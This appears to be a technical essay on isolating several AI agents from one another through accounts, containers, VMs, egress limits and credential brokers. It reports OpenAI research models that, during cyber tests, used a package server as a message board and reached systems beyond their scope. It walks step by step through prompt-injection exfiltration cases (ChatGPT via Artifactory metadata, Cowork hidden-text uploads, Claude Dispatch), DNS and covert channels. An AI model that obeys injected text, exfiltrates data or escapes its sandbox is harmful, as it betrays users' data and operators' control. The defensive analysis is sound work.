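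| Yan and colleagues let environments share | They keep private |
|---|---|
| Program code | Files the agent creates or changes |
| Original data that nobody can change | Changes to databases |
| Running web servers that can separate requests by environment | Browser profiles, web sessions and caches |
| Other running programs whose changing state the system can separate | Display, window state and application settings |

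If the system can't separate a component's changing state between agents, each agent gets a private copy of that component. Open documents are a typical problem, because the file on disk may be private while the word processor still holds another agent's text in memory. Yan and colleagues stress that sharing a process doesn't by itself establish isolation.

Unlike Windows, the same design would give A and B identical copies of the Documents folder at the start, and neither would see the other's changes. This works well for training, where the environments don't need to share data. In the company, it would also stop A and B from exchanging files for legitimate reasons, so someone would have to decide which changes to carry across.

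CUA-Sandbox is built for efficiency, and nobody has tested it against an attacker. In 100 stress tests, Yan and colleagues reset an environment while its requests were still in progress. The system never mixed the old state with the new one, while a simpler version did every time. This is good evidence against accidental mix-ups during a reset. But the capsules depend on shared programs to keep them apart, so an attacker who took over one of those programs could presumably reach every capsule it serves. The rule about writing also doesn't stop agents from reading the shared original, so a login left in it could spread to every environment, just as it could spread to TClone's branches.

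### Start-up time, memory and density

Yan and colleagues measured the cost of desktops with OSWorld, a collection of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. The table shows the results with eight environments running at once:

| | Docker | CUA-Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare the environments | 20.75 seconds | 5.84 seconds |
| Time to finish the batch | 27.48 seconds | 8.94 seconds |
| Memory per environment | 2,654 MiB | 837 MiB |
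| Additional storage per environment | 62.7 MiB | 29.1 MiB |

With 16 environments, the memory used per environment hardly changed. If memory were the only limit, a computer with 16 GiB (about 17 GB) free could hold 6 of the Docker environments or 19 of the others. The limits would be lower if processor capacity ran out first, and Yan and colleagues didn't measure the maximum. In a separate comparison of resource use, they report a much smaller memory saving for the desktop, a factor of 1.45 instead of about 3.2.

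The paper claims larger savings for websites, with up to 6.2 times as many environments per second, each using 9.2 times less memory and 504 times less storage. These factors come from VisualWebArena, a collection of tasks on imitation websites, but the paper's measurements for it conflict. A table in the appendix implies factors of about 4.3, 1.7 and 390. The savings may be real, but the headline figures need to be corrected or explained.

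An operator of working agents would save less memory in any case. With eight web environments, running one copy of the website's server instead of eight cut the memory used by the imitation sites' own software from 15,560 to 3,261 MiB, while the agents and their browsers used about 7,000 MiB under both methods. The company doesn't run the payroll site's server, so it wouldn't get that saving. The desktop results are a better guide, although they too come from training environments.

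Agents also succeeded more often in CUA-Sandbox than in Docker in all 12 comparisons. Most differences were small, but Muse-Glimmer-30B rose from 24.4% to 34.4% on OSWorld. A faster set-up shouldn't make a model that much better at its tasks. Environment errors count as failures, so fewer crashes could explain the rise. Either way, the two environments evidently weren't equivalent for that model. Yan and colleagues call for tests of isolation with more varied changes to the data.

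For the other boundaries, the available figures come mostly from vendors. Microsoft says its agent workspace is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations, but gives no number. AWS's *Features of Amazon WorkSpaces Applications* lists a wait of one to two minutes for a desktop that starts on demand. AWS's *Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents FAQs* lists an hourly charge for each machine, plus a per-second charge while an agent is connected. Running three agents on separate machines would therefore incur the hourly charge three times.

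AWS says that putting several users on one machine can cut costs substantially, but only if the machine stays full. A machine with room for ten users costs the same when only one is left, and AWS can't shut it down until that user has finished. AWS's *Manage Multi-Session Fleet Instances* says such a machine may also run so long that it misses security updates, whereas AWS recycles a single-user machine after every session. Agents that run on a schedule would fill a machine more evenly than people do, so sharing could save more with agents. However, the company has only three agents, and the two extra machines would probably cost little compared with a leaked payroll.

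### The three agents behind each boundary

The company could reasonably give payroll its own virtual machine and put A and C under separate accounts on another. A breakout from A's account would then not reach the salaries, and the company would pay for two machines instead of three. But if C's mailbox can receive password resets for payroll, C should have its own machine too.

The table shows what a compromised A could do to B and C if the same boundary separated all three. It assumes that A has a command line and can use its whole desktop, each agent has its own browser logins, and the operator has set permissions correctly. "Blocked" means that A would have to break the boundary. The lower rows look alike because separate accounts already close the ordinary routes, and stronger boundaries mainly make a breakout harder.

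| Boundary | Reading files | Using web sessions | Seeing the screen | Sending input | Cross-agent injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser context or profile | Possible | Possible through the others' open windows | Possible | Possible | Possible through files, the clipboard and the screen |
| Account with its own desktop session | Only in folders open to both accounts | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Possible through common folders and messages |
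| Container | Only in folders connected to both containers | Blocked | Blocked, unless they use one display | Blocked, unless they use one display | Possible through connected folders and messages |
| Lightweight virtual machine | Only in folders connected to both machines | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Possible through connected folders and messages |
| Full virtual machine | Only in folders connected to both machines | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Possible through connected folders and messages |

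## What separately sandboxed agents still share

Suppose the company gives each of its three agents its own virtual machine and removes every shared folder. The agents may still fetch software from one package server, send web traffic through one proxy, sign in as one employee and get their tasks from one management service. These shared systems run outside the sandboxes and have to accept requests from the agents to work. If agent A is compromised, it may be able to use them to reach agent B or send data out without breaking out of its virtual machine.

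### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) named the problem of running someone else's program on private data while making sure that it passes the data to nobody else. Denying the program access to other people's files isn't enough, because it can release the data through any service it is allowed to use. It could save the data in a file that its author can read, or encode a few digits in the bill it issues for its work. Lampson called a route that nobody meant to carry information a "covert channel". For example, a program could slow the machine down and speed it up in a pattern that another program detects.

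Lampson concluded that any program a confined program calls must also be confined, unless the customer can trust it. For an agent, those programs include the package server and the proxy.

One agent can send another a message whenever it can write to a place the other can read. An operator therefore has to check that no such place exists, either on the machines or in outside services. This test is stricter than the one Yan and colleagues used for CUA-Sandbox, which only required that no two environments write to the same place, but it still misses covert channels.

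Covert channels are usually slow. Suppose agents can only read from the package server, but the server keeps a copy of each package anyone requests. If A requests a rare package, B may notice that it now arrives faster, which conveys one bit. Sending a 3,000-byte salary list this way would take 24,000 packages. If the server also lets A attach a note to a package, A can send the whole list almost at once.

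### The coerced insider

In September 2026, the security firm Check Point reported that ChatGPT's sandboxes shared a service with a text field of this kind. OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026) dates the report to September 8.

ChatGPT runs code in containers that have no direct internet access and can't contact containers belonging to other accounts. The code often needs extra libraries, so OpenAI let the containers fetch them from an internal copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. Artifactory can attach short named values, called properties, to each file it stores. The credentials inside the containers let them write these properties as well as read them (Divya, 2026, *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*).

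According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, Check Point researchers wrote a property from one account's container and read it from another's moments later. They could split longer data into pieces and reassemble it at the other end. They needed no stolen password or extra privileges.

The full attack had four steps:

1. The attacker gets an instruction into the victim's session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to do this: a prompt that the victim pastes in, a shared conversation, or a custom GPT, which is a version of ChatGPT with someone else's standing instructions. The instruction tells ChatGPT to look for commands in the package server's metadata.
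2. From a different account, the attacker writes a command there.
3. The victim asks an ordinary question. ChatGPT answers it, and also reads the command and carries it out.
4. ChatGPT writes the result to the package server, and the attacker's container collects it.

In Check Point's demonstration, the victim had connected a Gmail account to ChatGPT, which retrieved email data and passed it to the attacker's session while answering an unrelated request. The victim saw no sign of this in the answer, only a "Talked to Gmail" label that appeared afterward, too late to refuse.

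The attack required the victim to bring the instruction into a session that had access to something worth stealing. The attacker could not simply choose a ChatGPT account and read its mail, as ilsoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* stresses. Check Point also names Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and GitHub as possible targets, but its demonstration used Gmail and doesn't show how often ChatGPT would follow such an instruction.

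The attacker could have put the whole command in the original instruction, so the package server was probably useful mainly as a way out of a container that had no internet access. It also let the attacker change the command after the victim had opened the conversation. eSecurity Planet compares the case with ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration by the security firm Radware in which a malicious email led ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to send inbox data to the attacker's server. Blocking unknown servers would have closed that route, but not the one through OpenAI's own package server.

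OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the Artifactory instance, and the channel no longer worked when Check Point published its report. Check Point warns that other products may have the same design. It calls an assistant in this position a "coerced insider" because the assistant has legitimate access and outside text leads it to misuse that access. Such an assistant is an example of what Hardy called a confused deputy.

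OpenAI's own research models had already used a package server in a similar way. According to ilsoftware.it, OpenAI said in August that models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests had written files to Artifactory and used it as a message board. They then found ways to have Artifactory make internet requests for them. Their activity eventually reached parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models used different weaknesses from those in Check Point's attack and found them without an outside attacker's help.

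If the company's three virtual machines use one package server, agent A could leave messages in the package metadata, but agent B would have no reason to look for them unless something had already told it to. It would be more dangerous if A could change the packages themselves, because B could then run A's code the next time it installed one. Read access is enough for the agents, and packages should be published from a separate account that no agent can use.

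### A shared proxy, project, account and destination

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in micro-VMs and keeps their credentials outside, where a proxy on the host signs the agents' requests to services such as GitHub. PCQuest describes a flaw in this arrangement, CVE-2026-136998, which Peyton Kennedy of the security firm Endor Labs discovered. The proxy was supposed to use each credential only at destinations the developer had approved. But if someone changed a third-party agent kit, an add-on that configures an agent, the proxy could disclose the credential to a new destination without new approval from the developer.

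The flaw affected 13 integrations that share credential-handling code, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The demonstration used a test Anthropic key, and the findings don't show that attackers have exploited the flaw widely. The flaw is present from version 0.43.0 up to, but not including, 0.55.0. Docker released version 0.55.0 on November 30, and it enforces the approved destinations. Anyone who used a suspect kit should also replace the keys.

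Google's agents instead shared a cloud project, which is a group of resources under common administration. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, reported in July that researchers had created a rogue agent on Google's AI platform with a single edit permission, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project. Because the attack began with permission to edit an agent, a malicious web page that took over an agent could lead to it only if that agent could edit agents. Companies do give some agents this permission for maintenance work, and it would be safer to keep those agents in a project of their own.

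A shared account can connect otherwise separate machines. Claude Dispatch lets people send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on their computer. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* shows that any browser extension able to control the claude.ai website could also send these tasks. In the demonstration, four prompts and automated clicks on the "Allow" buttons got Claude to install a package that opened the calculator. Claude hesitated at first, but continued after a reassuring follow-up message written as if by the user. The browser and Claude Desktop could be on different computers, as long as both were signed in to the same Claude account.

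Weizman reported the flaw on May 14. Anthropic accepted it as valid and planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October. Weizman objects that this leaves the underlying design in place, since Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions also let a website direct an agent on the user's machine. His employer, Forever Security, sells protection against this kind of attack, but it is hard to dispute his main point that being signed in to a website doesn't prove the user wanted a command to run. If A's browser and B's virtual machine used one Claude account, a compromised A could presumably type the task into the page and click "Allow" itself, without needing an extension.

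In the Cowork case, the shared element was a permitted network destination. Cowork ran code in a virtual machine that could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own. According to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*, PromptArmor got files out through Anthropic's address in January. The user had connected a folder of confidential documents. One document contained instructions, in tiny white text on a white background, for Claude to upload the largest file to Anthropic's file service with the attacker's access key. The file went to an approved address but arrived in the attacker's account, and Cowork never asked the user for approval.

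PromptArmor first tested its attack on Claude Haiku, the weakest Claude model, but a related attack also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, which was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. The researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed. PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged his report but did not fix the problem.

### Separate identities and website accounts

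Giving each agent an identity means giving it its own account at every service it uses, with permissions that match its job. An attacker who compromises one agent then gets only that agent's permissions. Microsoft's session-bound identities for cloud PCs are one version of this.

A flaw in ChatGPT's Agent Builder shows the danger of letting an agent inherit a person's identity. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* describes a specially made ChatGPT link that could create, authorise and start an agent on the victim's behalf. The agent had the victim's identity and access to company services, and could keep working long after the victim clicked the link. OpenAI has fixed the flaw. If each new agent had started with its own identity and no permissions, the forged agent would probably have been of little use until someone granted it access.

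The agents also need separate accounts on the websites they use, because the payroll site can't distinguish between agents that sign in as the same employee. B should have its own payroll account, limited to the parts of the site it needs, and A should have no payroll account. C could use a mailbox that receives only customer mail, which would also prevent it from seeing password-reset links for other accounts. Some sites charge for each user or offer only one level of access, and someone has to manage the additional logins, so the company may want to start with payroll and email.

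Separate accounts isolate agents only at services that limit what each account can see and change. Separate Claude accounts would have blocked the cross-machine version of Weizman's attack. In Check Point's attack, the attacker and the victim had separate ChatGPT accounts, but the package server let both write to the same metadata and read what the other had written.

A token can also limit what an agent may do and for how long. Suppose B's payroll work takes two hours a month. A permanent key is exposed for all of the month's roughly 720 hours, while a token that the company issues for each job and cancels afterward is exposed for two, or about 0.3% of the time. The shorter exposure helps most against an attacker who steals the key at a random moment. An attacker who has left an instruction on B's machine can wait for payroll day, so restricting the token to certain actions matters as much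 as shortening its life. PCQuest adds that reusing one key across several projects makes a leak more damaging.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

An allowlist of websites may not cover everything that leaves a machine. Before contacting a website, a computer sends the site's name to a DNS server to get its numerical address. The query may pass through several servers before reaching one that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data that an agent has encoded in the names it looks up, even if the agent never opens a web page there. A name can have up to 253 characters, which leaves room for roughly 140 bytes of data, so the 3,000-byte salary list would take a little over 20 lookups.

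In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a path from ChatGPT's supposedly isolated containers to the internet. The path used DNS and worked in both directions, so an attacker could also send commands into the container, according to Security Point Break (2026). Docker Sandboxes had a similar gap. Its allowlist covered web traffic, but its DNS server forwarded any lookup without checking the list, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), which rates the flaw as medium (5.7 out of 10). An operator can close this route by answering lookups only for approved names.

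In February, OpenAI introduced an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts its contact with external systems to make data theft by prompt injection harder. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported in November that malicious content could get around these restrictions through a flaw, since patched, in ChatGPT's preview of web code. These cases suggest that an operator who allows only approved destinations, as NVIDIA advises, should also send all permitted traffic through a single checkpoint, because when each feature has its own path out, it is easy to overlook one.

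Even a complete checkpoint would have let the Cowork upload through if it checked only the address and not whose account the request used. A package server that fetches files from the internet also needs its own limits, or an agent may use it to contact addresses the agent can't reach directly, as OpenAI's research models did.

### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a component outside the sandbox that holds secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf. The agent receives a placeholder to use in its requests instead of the real key. The broker checks each request and, if it is acceptable, replaces the placeholder with the key and sends the request on. A compromised agent can't copy a key it has never had, though it can still ask the broker to use the key.

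How well the broker protects keys depends on what it checks. It should tie each key to a destination, and a change in the agent's configuration shouldn't alter that destination without new approval, as it could with Docker's proxy. The broker should also check the action, so that an agent meant to read invoices can't delete them. The Cowork case shows that it should reject keys the agent brings from elsewhere, because they may belong to an attacker.

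Brokers work better for programs that use keys than for agents that use websites. When B signs in to payroll, the site sends B's browser a new session cookie, which is also a secret. To protect it, the broker would have to decrypt the traffic, keep the real cookie and give the browser a substitute. It would also have to catch any token that the site stores elsewhere in the browser. This may be feasible for one payroll site, but would be much harder to do reliably for every site an agent visits.

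### Airlock's two virtual machines

A broker is useless if the agent can take it over. In *Airlock* (not the fault-containment proposal of the same name), researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft put the agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines. Both are confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor hides even from the computer's main operating system. The supervisor's machine provides the agent's only network connection and its only storage. Airlock builds on OpenShell, Nvidia's software for isolating agents.

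When the agent tries to open a web page, its request goes to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the destination and the method, which indicates whether the request fetches or sends data. If the policy permits the request, the supervisor opens the connection from its own machine. The supervisor is also the credential broker, so the agent has only fake credentials. A similar monitor checks the agent's access to files.

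The design assumes that the attacker has complete control of the agent's machine, including the kernel. As long as the supervisor's machine, the processor and its built-in software are not compromised, the file and network rules still apply and the agent can't read the real credentials. Even if the agent finds another way onto the network, it still won't have those credentials.

Airlock also logs file access and connections, and copies the log to a ledger outside the computer where entries can be added but never changed. Each new encrypted web connection has to wait until its entry is in the ledger. An attacker who later takes over the supervisor as well can hide at most the last few seconds of file access, unencrypted web requests and DNS lookups from before the takeover. The log would help the company establish which files A had opened and which servers it had contacted.

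The researchers report that Airlock reduced file performance and the speed of short network messages by less than 15%. Throughput fell by 51–70% compared with a connection inside one virtual machine, so large transfers would take about two to three times as long. The researchers expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks. But no commercial processor yet has the Arm security features that Airlock needs, so they measured it on a small development board that imitates those features in software. Bringing Airlock to AMD and Intel processors would require those companies' cooperation.

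Airlock pairs every agent's machine with a supervisor's machine, so the company's three agents would need six virtual machines. An agent's tools and sub-agents run in the agent's machine, and Airlock doesn't protect them from one another. It also leaves some covert channels open, such as the timing of the agent's activity. A website can also leak a credential to the agent by repeating it in a response.

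A simple Airlock policy that checked only a request's destination and method would have stopped the earlier attack on ChatGPT but not the one on Cowork. ChatGPT's containers only needed to fetch packages, so a rule against sending data to the package server would have kept them from writing to its metadata. Cowork had to send data to Anthropic's address to use the model, so the policy could not have distinguished the file upload from ordinary use.

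### Actions the agent may take

A malicious note could cause B to replace an employee's bank details. B has its own identity, a fresh token and permission to update bank details, so the broker confirms that the right agent is making a permitted change at the right website and adds the credential. *Airlock* excludes misuse of authorized services from its guarantees, and its policy checks don't establish why an agent is making a request.

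A broker may not be able to tell one action from another. Many web applications send all their changes to a single URL with the same HTTP method, so updating a phone number can look much like updating a bank account unless the broker interprets the contents of the request. A few rules written for the payroll site could solve this, but they would need maintenance whenever the site changed.

The company could instead have the employee enter each new account number in a list that no agent can write to, and have the broker let B submit only numbers from that list. A malicious note could still make B submit a change early or not at all, but it couldn't introduce the attacker's account. A daily limit on changes is cruder but easier to set up. If the broker allows five changes a day and each employee earns $3,000 a month, the attacker can divert at most another $15,000 of monthly pay for each day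 that nobody notices.

The table shows what reasonable rules would leave open for the company's agents:

| Agent | What the broker allows | What a compromised agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A, supplier research | Visit most websites, with no credentials | Send out anything it has read, and give the company false prices |
| B, payroll | Read salaries and enter bank details from the employee's list | Omit or delay changes, and pass salaries to any service it may write to |
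| C, email | Read one mailbox and send replies | Send private messages from that mailbox to a stranger |

C's row is the hardest to improve. The company can't list every correct reply in advance, and a limit on the number of emails would have to be high enough for a busy day. It could restrict C to answering people who have already written to the mailbox, but the attacker is one of those people. The remaining option is to have a person approve the emails, as under Meta's Rule of Two. This works only if the person checks both the recipient and the contents. OpenAI's "Always ask" setting, which eSecurity Planet recommends after the Check Point case, requires this kind of approval before a connected app acts.
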